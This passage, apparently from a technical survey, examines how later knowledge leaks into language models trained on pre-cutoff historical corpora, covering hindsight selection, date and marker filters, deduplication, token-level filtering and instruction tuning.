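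Others thought the matter was nearly settled. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed that thin dust around the sun, which also causes a faint glow after sunset, accounted for Mercury's motion and the smaller discrepancies. In 1909 Campbell, who later wrote the Academy's memoir, published an article on the end of the search for Vulcan called "The Closing of a Famous Astronomical Problem".

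*Special and General Relativity*, Einstein's popular book first published in 1917, leaves out almost all of this uncertainty. It describes Newton's theory as confirmed for every planet, with Mercury the "sole exception". This is a fair summary, given how weak the evidence for Mars was, but Einstein made it after finding a theory that explained Mercury.

How much such a sentence discloses depends on what the reader already believed. A reader who thought the five discrepancies equally likely to need a new law would gain log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, from learning that it was Mercury's. Somebody impressed by Newcomb's margins of error might already have given Mercury a probability of 1/2 and would gain one bit. A follower of Seeliger might have given it 1/16 and would gain four bits. The training data of a model trained on the astronomy of 1910 would include all of these opinions, and nobody knows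 how much each would influence the model.

Lightman and Gingerich, in *When Do Anomalies Begin?*, argue that scientists recognise some facts as anomalies only after a new theory has explained them, and until then ignore them or take them as given. They call this retrorecognition. MIT News' *Anomalies Reveal Features of Scientific Process* lists natural selection among their cases, reporting that before Darwin most scientists ignored or accepted observations that creationism could not explain.

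Physicists had known since Newton that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, and most treated this as a plain fact. Einstein made it the starting point of a theory of gravity. If a corpus meant to end in 1900 contains a later book with a chapter on why all bodies fall alike, the book introduces a question that few physicists were asking in 1900. That is probably a bigger hint than any emphasis on Mercury, because so many other accepted facts could have been questioned instead.

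### Whether models can put hints together

Hints matter less if a model cannot use them. During training it processes one passage at a time, and the reading list, the subject heading and the obituary may be billions of tokens apart. Researchers use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for the ability to draw a conclusion from separate training documents without having them together in a prompt.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, were concerned that a developer might delete every document that states a hazardous fact and still leave enough evidence for a model to infer it. To test this, they further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 short exchanges. Each gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a name such as City 50337. The five places named this way were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at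 least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added some error to the distances, so a single exchange was not enough to identify a place.

They trained ten models this way and then asked them what the places were. On average, the models gave the right city 56 percent of the time. The models also put 57 percent probability on the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although the training exchanges never mentioned food or countries.

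The other tasks gave weaker results. GPT-3.5 learned from pairs of numbers to write out most of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14, but it had trouble with more complicated ones. When it had to apply one learned function to the result of another, it did only 6 percent better than the baseline. In another task, the examples came from two unnamed functions. The models predicted the numbers almost perfectly but did poorly at picking the two functions from a list.

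Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 models on coin flips and showed that a model can absorb a hint without being able to report it reliably. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time from one that does so 70 percent of the time with 90 percent confidence. The models often answered questions about the coins incorrectly. But models trained on the 80 percent coin consistently gave "80 percent" a higher probability than the others did, and the researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin 22 of 24 models had seen.

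Training on the examples also worked better than putting up to 200 of them in the prompt, so a model that fails to combine hints in conversation may still have combined them in training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could combine hints in realistic settings, where the evidence is mixed in with a lot of irrelevant text.

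Another difference for a historical language model is that GPT-3.5 had to match the distances to Paris, a city already described many times in its training data. Deciding which of several known anomalies matters is a similar task, since the candidates are all in the corpus. But these experiments are poor evidence about whether a model could produce a theory that no document describes.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, and the model could then name at least one of them from sample replies. This is closer to science than naming a city is, because the model uses facts from training to explain a new observation. But *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that many results of this type need little reasoning. The extra training adds nearly the same adjustment to the model's internal state whatever the prompt,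 which pushes all its output towards one concept.

Such a push can affect a model's behavior broadly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that when Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names, it began to behave in general as if it were living in that century. The model could do this because it had read about the nineteenth century. A few modern spellings in an 1890 corpus could not make a model behave as if it were 1950 in the same way, because the model would have no knowledge of 1950 to draw on.

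Two studies from 2026 came closer to reproducing a cutoff by removing information from the training text and measuring what the models could still do. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text. They tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with four plausible wrong answers.

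| Persian training text | Removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that name neither | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| No Persian at all | all | 26.0% |

Deleting the sentences that state the facts therefore caused less than half of the full drop. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model picked up the rest from the surrounding text. Some of that text does more than hint at the facts. For example, the deletion may remove "Einstein moved to Princeton in 1933" but leave the next sentence, "He died there in 1955", which comes close to stating the fact when combined with an earlier mention of the town. Some of the remaining correct answers also came from English. Still, a builder who deletes only the sentences describing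 a later discovery should expect some of the information to remain.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) worked mainly with chess. In one experiment they trained models to predict moves but left out all training on how to reply to a check, an attack on the king. At its last measurement, one such model still put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model. But the legal reply it rated most likely was the move actually played in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for the fully trained model and 30 percent by chance. The replies to check were still in the games given to this model as input, although it was never trained to predict them. The researchers therefore trained other models only on games without checks, and these did almost as well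 as fully trained ones at picking the move played.

The models trained on games without checks had never seen a reply to a check, but they had learned what a good move looks like from the rest of the game. A historical model may likewise rank possible explanations fairly well from period text alone, and a tester who assumes it can't will mistake this ability for leakage.

Marosi and Antal also found that when they gave the missing training back, the models reached the target level with less than 1 percent of the data that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5 percent counting some preparatory steps. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data, so most of the reduction came from what the models had already partly learned. The amount of data needed also fell as the models improved. The returned data taught the skill directly, so the result does not measure the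 effect of hints. But it suggests that a better model will learn more from the same few pages of later text, and that a corpus clean enough for a small model may not be clean enough for its successor.

### Selection by hindsight

A builder could remove every later word and still have the 1911 paper where the editors of 1922 put it. The general argument that a perfectly dated corpus can leak runs as follows:

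1. After the cutoff, people decide which old texts to keep, reprint and scan.
2. Some of their decisions depend on what had by then turned out to be true or important.
3. A model gives a higher probability to what it reads more often.
4. The model therefore gives ideas that later succeeded a higher probability than the writing of their own time would justify.

Hindsight affects the choice of what to include in some collections but not others. It clearly does in an archive of business news that covers only firms still trading years later. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) use this example in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* to show that selection alone can leak information about the future. A library that bought a newspaper in 1890 because it was local also made a selection, but without later knowledge.

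The third premise follows from how training works, and Oji and colleagues' results give some evidence for it. They looked at facts that the model knew in English but whose subjects they had removed from the Persian text. When the subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, the model did little better in Persian than one that had never read Persian. When the subject appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model was right about half the time. However, these figures measure recall. A model that has often read about a theory will mention it more readily, but it may also learn to reject the theory if most of those texts attack it.

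The size of the leak depends on how unequal the selection is. Suppose writers of 1890 discussed eight explanations of some fact equally often, and libraries later scanned texts about the one that proved right at three times the rate of the others. That explanation then accounts for three in ten of the scanned mentions instead of one in eight. If the model's probabilities follow these frequencies, the selection leaks log₂(0.3 / 0.125), or about 1.3 bits. If the libraries had scanned the same share of the texts about each explanation, the selection would leak nothing, however small that share was.

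The most serious objection is that large-scale scanning is often indiscriminate. The Polish corpus for Wieszcz-XIX largely supports this. Nearly all of its Internet Archive documents are issues of periodicals, which hold 81.2 percent of the text from that source. A library that scans thirty years of a newspaper takes in everything, including the failed predictions, quack remedies and share prices. It is hard to see how anyone could have chosen among the articles by whether they turned out to be right. Wolne Lektury, which publishes literature that later generations still read, is probably the collection most open to hindsight, and it supplies only 0.7 percent of the corpus's text.

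One source, the Jagiellonian Digital Library in Kraków, supplied 78.6 percent of the text in this corpus, so its decisions about what to scan first affect most of what the model read. Kocur warns that a region or type of writing that this library under-collected will be just as scarce in the corpus. The library chooses among whole newspapers and journals, and a librarian may well prefer a title that later became famous. But much of the imbalance comes from the library's location and would give a model little help in guessing what happened after 1918. Of the Internet Archive documents, 62 percent were published in Austria-Hungary, which then included Kraków, and only 22.8 percent in the Russian Empire, which included Warsaw.

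The result might be different for a corpus made mostly of books. Publishers decide separately whether to reprint each book, often based on what has happened since it first came out. Reprinting can also put many copies of a successful book in a corpus, while a forgotten rival appears once or not at all.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, only partly corrects this imbalance. Kocur's program compared documents by their runs of five words and removed 418 of them, or 0.225 percent of the corpus, mostly repeated scans of the same book or newspaper issue. It could not match a clean modern transcription with a scan of an older edition, because spelling and recognition errors leave them with few identical runs. After this step, Kocur set aside 2,944 documents for testing and found that 180 of them, about 6 percent, still shared at least half of their text with the training documents.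 Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of each text, so ten different books about the successful theory would all remain, and the rival theory's unscanned books would still be missing.

Nobody seems to have measured the size of the whole effect for a historical language model. One way to do so would be to use a list of works compiled at the time, such as the *International Catalogue of Scientific Literature*, which recorded scientific publications from 1901 to 1914 as they appeared. A builder could train a second model on a random sample of the listed works and compare the surprisal of a later discovery under the two models. The difference would estimate the hindsight in the first corpus, in bits. Some of the sampled works would be ones that no library has scanned, and the builder would have to find and scan them, since leaving them out would bring back the same selection.

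## What filters remove and what they miss

Filters can only find and delete text written after the cutoff date. They cannot restore a book that nobody scanned, so they do not correct selection by hindsight. Builders of historical language models combine several filtering methods, which rely on the catalogue date, telltale words, writing style or similarity to another text.

### Date filters

A date filter rejects every file whose record gives a year after the cutoff. It is easy to apply and probably removes most of the later text. One of the smaller sources for TypewriterLM is a collection of Royal Society papers that runs from 1665 to 1996, according to Luo and colleagues. Filtering it by date keeps eight decades of later science out of a model with a 1913 cutoff. Date filtering suits journal articles because each has its own date. It fails when one date covers a whole serial, or when a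 new edition is recorded under the date of the old one.

For Wieszcz-XIX, Kocur searched the Internet Archive for Polish items dated 1800 to 1918 and found about 358,000. After Kocur checked language and text quality and added the texts from Wolne Lektury, the collection held 298,102 documents. Kocur then searched it for later text and published the rules used, along with a list of the documents those rules removed.

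### Marker lists and the Polish audit

A marker is a word, name, date or phrase that builders take as a sign of later writing. The ideal marker is common after the cutoff and absent before it, but few words qualify. Kocur read candidate words in context and rejected more than he added. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914. The Polish words for tank, airfield and aeroplane were in print by 1918, and political agitators used the phrase "Polish People's Republic" between 1905 and 1907, decades before a state had that name. The final list includes "Hitler", "Gestapo", "NKVD" and the words for fascism and a Soviet collective farm.

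The years mentioned in a document are also poor markers of when it was written. A newspaper of 1908 mentioned a loan running until 1968, a canal law of 1911 included estimates starting in 1923, and a comic story of 1905 was set in 1953. Scanning errors also produced false dates, such as when 1289 in the encyclopedia became 1989. Kocur therefore counted a later year only if the document also used enough of the newer spelling, such as *komisja* rather than *komisya*. The table gives the full set of rules.

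| Reason for excluding a document | Documents |
|---|---|
| A strong marker, such as "Hitler" | 450 |
| Publisher's wording, such as "copyright" or an ISBN | 900 |
| A weaker marker, such as "computer" or a web address, with at least 50% newer spelling | 1,532 |
| Two later years with at least 80% newer spelling, or three with at least 20% | 525 |
| Wolne Lektury's own classification, or a known late translation | 277 |
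| A scan from a modern lending collection | 13 |
| A near-duplicate of a longer document | 418 |
| Kocur's own reading | 33 |

In total, 3,733 documents broke at least one rule, and they held 2.47 percent of the collection's bytes, or about 171 million tokens. The rows add up to 4,148 because some documents broke more than one rule.

Requiring two signs together prevents many false alarms but lets some late documents through. After settling the rules, Kocur reread documents that had narrowly passed and found a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920. It had two later dates, but only 68 percent of the relevant words had the newer spelling. Kocur kept another 249 documents that had three or more later dates but mostly old spelling, because this pattern usually came from misread numbers, and published a list of them for review. A 1925 magazine that still used the old spelling would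 show the same pattern. The rules can also exclude a genuine issue of *Dziennik Polski*, which already used the newer spelling almost everywhere, if it has just two later dates in mentions of long-term loans.

Before searching for later years, Kocur's program deleted lines in which too few of the words consisted of letters, to get rid of tables and garbled text. Those lines held 47 percent of all the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029, so the search missed those numbers. It would be better to search for dates before deleting the lines.

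The later text known to remain after filtering comes from Wolne Lektury and makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the corpus's bytes. That is roughly 2.7 to 26 million of the corpus's 6.746 billion tokens, and Kocur trained the models on them twice. The upper figure would be about half of all the text from Wolne Lektury. Nobody has a figure for the later text in the scanned newspapers and books that make up the other 99 percent of the corpus.

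### Why the cleaning markers cannot check the cleaning

After Kocur's exclusions, the number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero, and the number containing "copyright" fell from 641 to zero. The rules exclude every document with those words, so any other result would have meant a fault in the program. These counts can't be used to detect late documents that never used the words.

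Suppose a corpus has 1,000 late pages, and 600 of them contain a word from the builder's list. The program deletes those 600, and a new search with the same list finds nothing, although 400 late pages remain. Held-out markers, which are words the builder keeps out of the cleaning rules, can reveal some of them. If these markers matched 200 late pages before cleaning and 80 afterwards, the cleaning removed 60 percent of the pages they matched. Such estimates are probably too high for the corpus as a whole, because markers tend to occur together. A page that mentions the Gestapo is likely to mention Hitler too, while a late book on gardening may mention neither.

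Liu ran both kinds of check on the Lüshi-1840 corpus. The name of the Guangxu reign (1875 to 1908) occurred 2,633 times in the training file for the first model and not at all in the new file. Liu points out that this shows only that the rules ran. He then searched for markers the rules had not used and found several kinds of later text.

One group came from prefaces dated 1841 to 1850, which the rules missed. Chinese writers dated documents by the year of the emperor's reign, and the Daoguang reign lasted from 1821 to 1850. About two thirds of that reign came before the 1840 cutoff, so the rules could not filter by its name and started with the next reign, in 1851. Liu found 14 of the missed dates in 11 books. Catching them requires a rule that checks the year number as well as the reign name.

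Other late notes had dates in a form that the rules did not cover. Chinese writers also named years by a sixty-year cycle, so the same name can mean 1801 or 1861. The closing notes of 1914 and 1921 mentioned earlier were among those the rules missed. A note from 1857 passed because its writer used a variant character in the name of the reign. A search for Japanese era names produced 44 matches, but 29 were misreadings or Chinese eras with the same name. The other 15 were notes by Japanese copyists and editors, dated from 1841 to 1928.

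The search also found the four probably late books mentioned earlier. They contain 640,000 characters, or 0.05 percent of the corpus, but Liu calls them uncertain because some of the evidence shows only when a book was printed or its compiler was born. He has no total for the other kinds of later text. The released scripts now include the missing rules, so anyone who uses them to clean the corpus will need new markers to check the result.

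Kocur tested the finished model, rather than the corpus, with held-out markers. He measured the surprisal of sentences containing any of 14 later words that were never in the rules, such as those for penicillin, radar and helicopter. For the largest model, surprisal was 4.00 bits per byte on these sentences, 3.95 on sentences with words from the rules, and 0.89 on sentences with words of the period. This is good evidence that the exclusions removed more than the listed words, but the corpus could still contain a few million tokens of later text, which might never mention penicillin.

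### Classifiers that judge the language

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. An n-gram anachronism classifier learns from dated documents which n-grams are more common after the cutoff than before it, and uses them to estimate how likely a new document is to postdate the cutoff. It can use thousands of weak signs that no person would put on a list. But if it scores a document as a whole, a short later addition, such as a 500-word introduction to a 100,000-word book, has little effect on the result.

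Levine and colleagues used a classifier of this type on talkie's training corpus. The model still learned about Roosevelt's presidency, his New Deal economic reforms, and some details of the Second World War and its aftermath. In one run of Luo and colleagues' tests, talkie correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933 but described it vaguely, saying that Congress set up a council that year to plan reconstruction.

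Text from the 1930s is hard to filter out because most of its vocabulary was already in use by the end of 1930. Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York, his cousin Theodore had been president, and "new deal" was an ordinary phrase. Hitler's party had just become the second largest in the German parliament, so his name is a much weaker marker for a 1930 cutoff than for Kocur's. Text from the late 1940s should be easier to recognise. The details about the war's aftermath may have come from short additions to older works, but this is a guess, since nobody has traced them to particular documents.

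Language models can also estimate when a text was written. In *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Raihan and Zampieri (2026) gave several models short passages of British English and asked which of three seventy-year periods each passage came from. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses passages from a period or wrongly assigns others to it. The table shows the results for two of the models, both given five examples first, and for an older method that learns from word frequencies in dated texts.

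| Length of passage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 50 tokens | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 100 tokens | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Both language models come from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But the older method did best on texts of ten tokens, about the length of a short footnote. The periods are also too broad for a cutoff. The last one runs from 1850 to 1920, so even a perfect answer would not distinguish a text written in 1912 from one written in 1915.

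A language model may also date a text by recognising the work instead of judging its language. Raihan and Zampieri's sample passages include the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which appears many times in any large model's training data, and they acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the test texts. Recognising a book is useful when its date is missing from the catalogue, and Liu's re-dating of Chinese books depended on it. But recognition gives the date of the original work, and a model given only the title and the first lines cannot detect notes added by a later editor.

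### Duplicates, paraphrases and translations

To remove duplicates, Kocur's program treated two documents as copies if they shared at least 80 percent of their distinct five-word runs. Comparing every pair of 298,102 documents would take too long, so the program first compared short numerical summaries. This shortcut misses about 23 percent of pairs exactly at the 80 percent threshold and about 1 percent of those at 90 percent. Liu removed a book if at least 70 percent of a sample of its clauses also occurred in a larger book. This removed 1,388 books.

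These methods reduce repetition but don't detect later text, and they may even favour it, because both builders kept the longest copy. If a 300-page novel also exists in a later edition with a 20-page introduction, the two share about 94 percent of their text, so the program would delete the original and keep the later edition. A builder could instead prefer the copy with the earliest year of printing.

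Developers of modern models use similar comparisons to remove benchmark questions from training data. A typical check looks for any run of 13 words that occurs in both a question and a training document. The question "By how many seconds of arc does light bend when it passes close to the sun?" has 16 words, so it contains four such runs. A textbook might say "A ray that grazes the solar edge is deflected by 1.7 arcseconds." The check would miss this answer because it doesn't share even two consecutive words with the question. It would also miss the answer in a German textbook, which would have even less wording in common with the question.

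*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that models trained on reworded or translated test questions scored much higher on the test, and that the usual checks missed those questions. A check based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, also missed the translated questions, because most language models give the same sentence quite different embeddings in different languages.

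When Levine and colleagues describe historical models as free of contamination, they cite a newer paper on the same problem, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They used embeddings to find the passages closest to each test question, and a language model to judge whether learning a passage would be enough to solve the question. They call a passage that would be enough a semantic duplicate. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

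They then took the semantic duplicates they had found and applied the checks that developers had described for several models. The table shows the share each check removed.

| Check | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: runs of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4: strings of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
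| All the checks they tried | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures probably understate how well the checks work. Olmo's developers had run their own check before the search, which should have removed the easiest duplicates to find. The search also defined duplicates broadly. One MBPP exercise is to compute the volume of a sphere, and a short program that uses the same formula in another language counts as a duplicate. Some people would consider training on such a program ordinary learning rather than contamination.

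Rewordings in the same language made up 10 percent of the Codeforces duplicates and 19 percent of the MBPP duplicates. Translations between human languages made up less than 2 percent of each. The largest group, 63 percent for Codeforces and 43 percent for MBPP, consisted of different problems with the same method of solution, which filters that compare wording cannot be expected to find.

Semantic duplicates also affected the scores. Spiesberger and colleagues took 125 murder mysteries from a reasoning benchmark, wrote four variants of each and mixed them into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on 125 other mysteries from the same benchmark than versions trained without the variants. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the version trained without variants scoring worse than before. Still, the results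 suggest that removing a test's exact questions from training data may not be enough if variants of similar questions remain.

Overlap checks are even less useful for enforcing a cutoff date, because nobody has a complete list of what to look for. A builder could search for sentences from Einstein's 1916 paper on general relativity. That would find a reprint but miss a popular lecture from 1921 that explains the same theory in different words.

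### Deleting documents, paragraphs or tokens

Once a builder has found later text, they must decide how much to delete around it. Kocur excluded whole documents, which suits a corpus of newspaper issues because each file is fairly short and a late marker usually means the whole issue is late. Liu's books were longer, so he deleted single paragraphs that contained late reign names, modern publishers or similar signs. This removed 2.1 million characters from 797 books, or 0.16 percent of the text. He dropped a whole book if the rules would have deleted 1,000 or more of its paragraphs. Luo and colleagues removed individual lines, such as library stamps, publishers' addresses and web links.

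Filters can also delete single tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on a subject instead of a date, trying to remove medicine from a model's training data while keeping biology and everything else. Radford, who also worked on talkie, had seen years earlier how little text a model may need to learn something. GPT-2's training data was meant to be in English, but some documents contained a sentence or two of French, and the model picked up basic French from them.

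Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens. It used the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can also refer to computers. In one version, the language model still read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, the researchers also replaced those tokens with a neutral symbol, so the model never saw them. For comparison, they used a second classifier to delete whole medical documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured surprisal on medical articles.

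The largest model trained with medical tokens replaced by neutral symbols predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document deletion, the figure was about 1/30. Document deletion had the weaker effect even though its classifier scored higher on its own test, with an F1 of 0.94 compared with 0.89 for the token classifier. A document that is mostly non-medical can still include a paragraph about a disease. The model trained without medical tokens did no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but it was also slightly worse at biology.

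Rathi and Radford also cite two 2025 studies, by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, in which deleting whole documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons suppressed the models' abilities in these subjects. The medical results suggest that deleting individual tokens instead would remove more of a model's ability in the filtered subject for the same loss of its other abilities.

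Rathi and Radford compared filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size and found that the filtered models fell further behind as size increased. The larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than the smaller filtered ones did. A larger historical model could likewise learn more from the same leftover text, even if it knows far less about later events than a modern model does. These results may therefore be compatible with the suggestion from Marosi and Antal's chess results that better models need cleaner data.

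Token filtering looks promising for editors' notes because it could remove a 1950 footnote and leave the novel intact. But filtering by date is probably harder than filtering out medical text, which has its own vocabulary, while most words in a later footnote also appear in the novel. The classifier would also need training examples with a reliable date for each passage, and a library record gives only one date for a whole book. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is very sensitive to wrong labels. Lowering the threshold, so that the filter also deletes doubtful tokens, makes up for a poor classifier but removes more text that should have stayed.

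### How much later text remains

The amount left after filtering depends on three numbers:

residue = size of corpus × contaminated share × miss rate

A filter's miss rate is the share of later text that it fails to remove. Talkie's corpus has 260 billion tokens. Suppose 1 percent of them came from later text before filtering, and the filter detected 99 percent of that text. It would leave 260 billion × 0.01 × 0.01, or 26 million tokens, which is 200 books at about 130,000 tokens per book. A filter that detected 90 percent would leave 2,000 books, and even one that detected 99.9 percent would leave 20.

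The 1 and 99 percent are assumptions, because nobody has published either figure for talkie. The Polish audit gives a rough idea of a realistic miss rate. Apart from duplicates, Kocur excluded about 2.2 percent of the collection. If all of that was later text and only the known residue got through, the rules missed between 2 and 14 percent of the later text. The true miss rate could be higher, since some of the excluded documents may have been genuine and the scanned sources probably contain later text that nobody has found. A miss rate of 1 percent would therefore be very good.

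Combining filters helps less when they miss the same books. Two filters that each miss 10 percent would together miss 1 percent if their errors were unrelated. But most of the methods here depend on distinctive words, so a late book without them could get past both a marker list and a classifier, and the combined miss rate would stay close to 10 percent. Checking where each scan came from adds more because it doesn't depend on the wording. Kocur used this check to find thirteen modern editions that his marker rules had passed.

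The total is also a poor guide to what the text contains. Twenty-six million tokens of 1930s seed catalogues would hardly affect a physics test, but a single chapter on general relativity could spoil it, even though the chapter is perhaps 10,000 tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the residue.

### What strict filtering costs

A stricter filter removes more later text but also more genuine old text. In the talkie example, 257.4 billion tokens are genuine. If the filter wrongly deletes 1 percent of them, it removes 2.574 billion genuine tokens, the same as the number of later tokens it correctly removes. Half of the deleted text would then be text the builder wanted to keep.

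Liu's filters dropped whole books totaling about 163 million characters because of their dates. Only 27 million of those characters were in books that the language model had dated after 1840. The rest were in modern editions of old works, books with no clear date, and books with too many signs of later editing. Much of that text is probably old, but separating it from the later material would have taken far more work.

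Filters for scanning quality remove genuine text too. To keep badly scanned pages out of TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues dropped every Harvard book with a quality score of 92 or below, and then every paragraph shorter than 100 characters. Many lines of dialogue and verse are that short, so plays and poems probably lost more than sermons. Kocur decided against dropping whole documents for having too many words that looked wrong. A limit of 5 percent would have removed 2.1 percent of the scanned text, and a limit of 3 percent would have removed 13.3 percent.

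Small changes in a threshold can remove important works. To test whether a document was in Polish, Kocur required very common Polish words to make up at least 3 percent of its words. A 5 percent minimum would have removed 373 files, including Orgelbrand's encyclopedia, which Kocur considers the densest available record of what a nineteenth-century Pole knew. His rule against lines with too few proper words did remove many tables and price lists, so the corpus has less of the numerical detail an economic historian might need.

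Date filters also favour works that scholars have already studied. Liu excluded 825 books because he could not establish when they were written, and he warns that this biases the corpus against poorly documented genres. Official histories, commentaries on the classics, and the Buddhist and Daoist canons dominate what remains. Liu included the canons without dating their individual books, while an anonymous book of remedies would have needed a date. If Lüshi-1840 fails a question about medicine in the 1830s, it may be because the filter removed the books a physician of the time would have read.

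## Later knowledge added or suppressed after the main training

Filters control the text used in a model's main training, but most builders then train it further. A model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on sample instructions paired with good responses. In a historical language model, this step can also introduce later knowledge, because a modern model usually writes the samples, judges the answers, or both.

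### How talkie learned to converse

Levine and colleagues took talkie's first sample conversations from old manuals and used no modern chat transcripts. They then used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold conversations with it, which became further training material. They acknowledge that this feedback shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically.

A modern judge can pass on later knowledge just by choosing between a model's answers. Suppose talkie gives two explanations of stomach ulcers, one attributing them to worry and the other to an infection. The judge may prefer the second because doctors learned in the 1980s that bacteria cause most ulcers. Training then makes talkie more likely to give that explanation, although every word of it came from talkie. Each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, but tuning can involve many thousands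 of choices. Most of them probably depend more on manners and clarity than on facts.

### Answers made only from old words

Luo and colleagues argue that asking a modern model to write in an old style isn't enough, because its choice of words still follows modern patterns. For TypewriterLM they used a procedure they call lexically grounded instruction tuning:

1. Start with a passage from a document dated before the cutoff.
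2. Compose an answer from that passage.
3. Have a program check that every word of the answer occurs either in the passage or on a short list of function words, such as "the", "this" and "thou". Numbers must occur in the passage. The program tolerates some changes of word ending and repairs words that OCR has split or run together.
4. Discard the answer if any word fails the check.
5. Generate an instruction that the answer could be a reply to.

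The team made a set of 1,000 examples this way. A language model ranked the candidates, Claude Opus wrote the instructions, and people checked them for later knowledge. The team added 30 longer dialogues, half of them from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the replies copied word for word. For a larger set, the team trained its own pre-1913 model to write a question for a given answer. A language model then removed incoherent pairs, leaving 287,860 pairs.

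The check prevents an answer from mentioning penicillin or the year 1918 unless the source passage does. It doesn't prevent every later idea, because an astronomy book of 1890 probably contains all the words in "light bends near the sun". It also relies on the date of the passage, so a misdated serial would pass. The check doesn't cover the instructions. Claude wrote the first thousand, and the pre-1913 model learned from them what a question looks like, so the larger set may also reflect modern ideas about what is worth asking.

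To measure the effect of the restriction, Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, whose builder had tuned it on answers that modern models wrote without it. GPT-4o-mini judged the two models' responses to 376 prompts that a historical model could reasonably answer. TypewriterLM won 46.5 percent of the comparisons after tuning on the small set and 42.0 percent after tuning on the large one. With so few prompts, chance could move the result for two equally good models by about five points, so only the second result is clearly a loss. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900 and might have been expected to win. The modern judge may also have favoured the more modern answers.

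The team also asked the models about historical events before and after tuning. The table shows how often the models gave correct information not already in the question.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, untuned | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, tuned | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, small set | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 20.3% | 0.6% |

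Talkie's score on later events rose from about three events to nine, out of 1,025. Tuning may have added that knowledge, but talkie also became six times as good at answering questions about earlier events, so it may only have become able to report what it had already learned. The changes for TypewriterLM amount to a few events each and don't favour either explanation.

For ChronoGPT, the point-in-time series, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used modern examples but filtered them. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* describes how they had GPT-4.1 screen public collections of instructions and responses. GPT-4.1 rejected anything that mentioned something introduced after 1999 and, to guard against indirect disclosure, any subject that became important only after that year. The researchers kept about 425,000 pairs, all of which GPT-4.1 had passed with the highest possible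 confidence.

They concede that the screen is imperfect. As a test, they asked the tuned models to complete lists of American presidents, and none correctly named a president from after its cutoff. This is modest evidence, since the models also missed 16 of 83 presidents from before their cutoffs.

### Telling a modern model what year it is

Training a historical model from scratch is expensive, and the result is much weaker than a current commercial model. The cheapest alternative is a prompted cutoff, an instruction such as "use only information available before May 1, 2009". The instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it works only if the model can avoid using the later information it has learned.

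Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this on GPT-4o and two other models. They counted an answer as a success if the instruction moved it away from the model's present-day answer. The models succeeded on about 82.5 percent of direct questions about facts, such as who is president, and 70 percent of questions about words whose meaning had changed. They succeeded on only 19.2 percent of questions where later events mattered only through their consequences. One of these questions set the cutoff at 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics took place. The right answer is 2020, the scheduled year, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the games to 2021.

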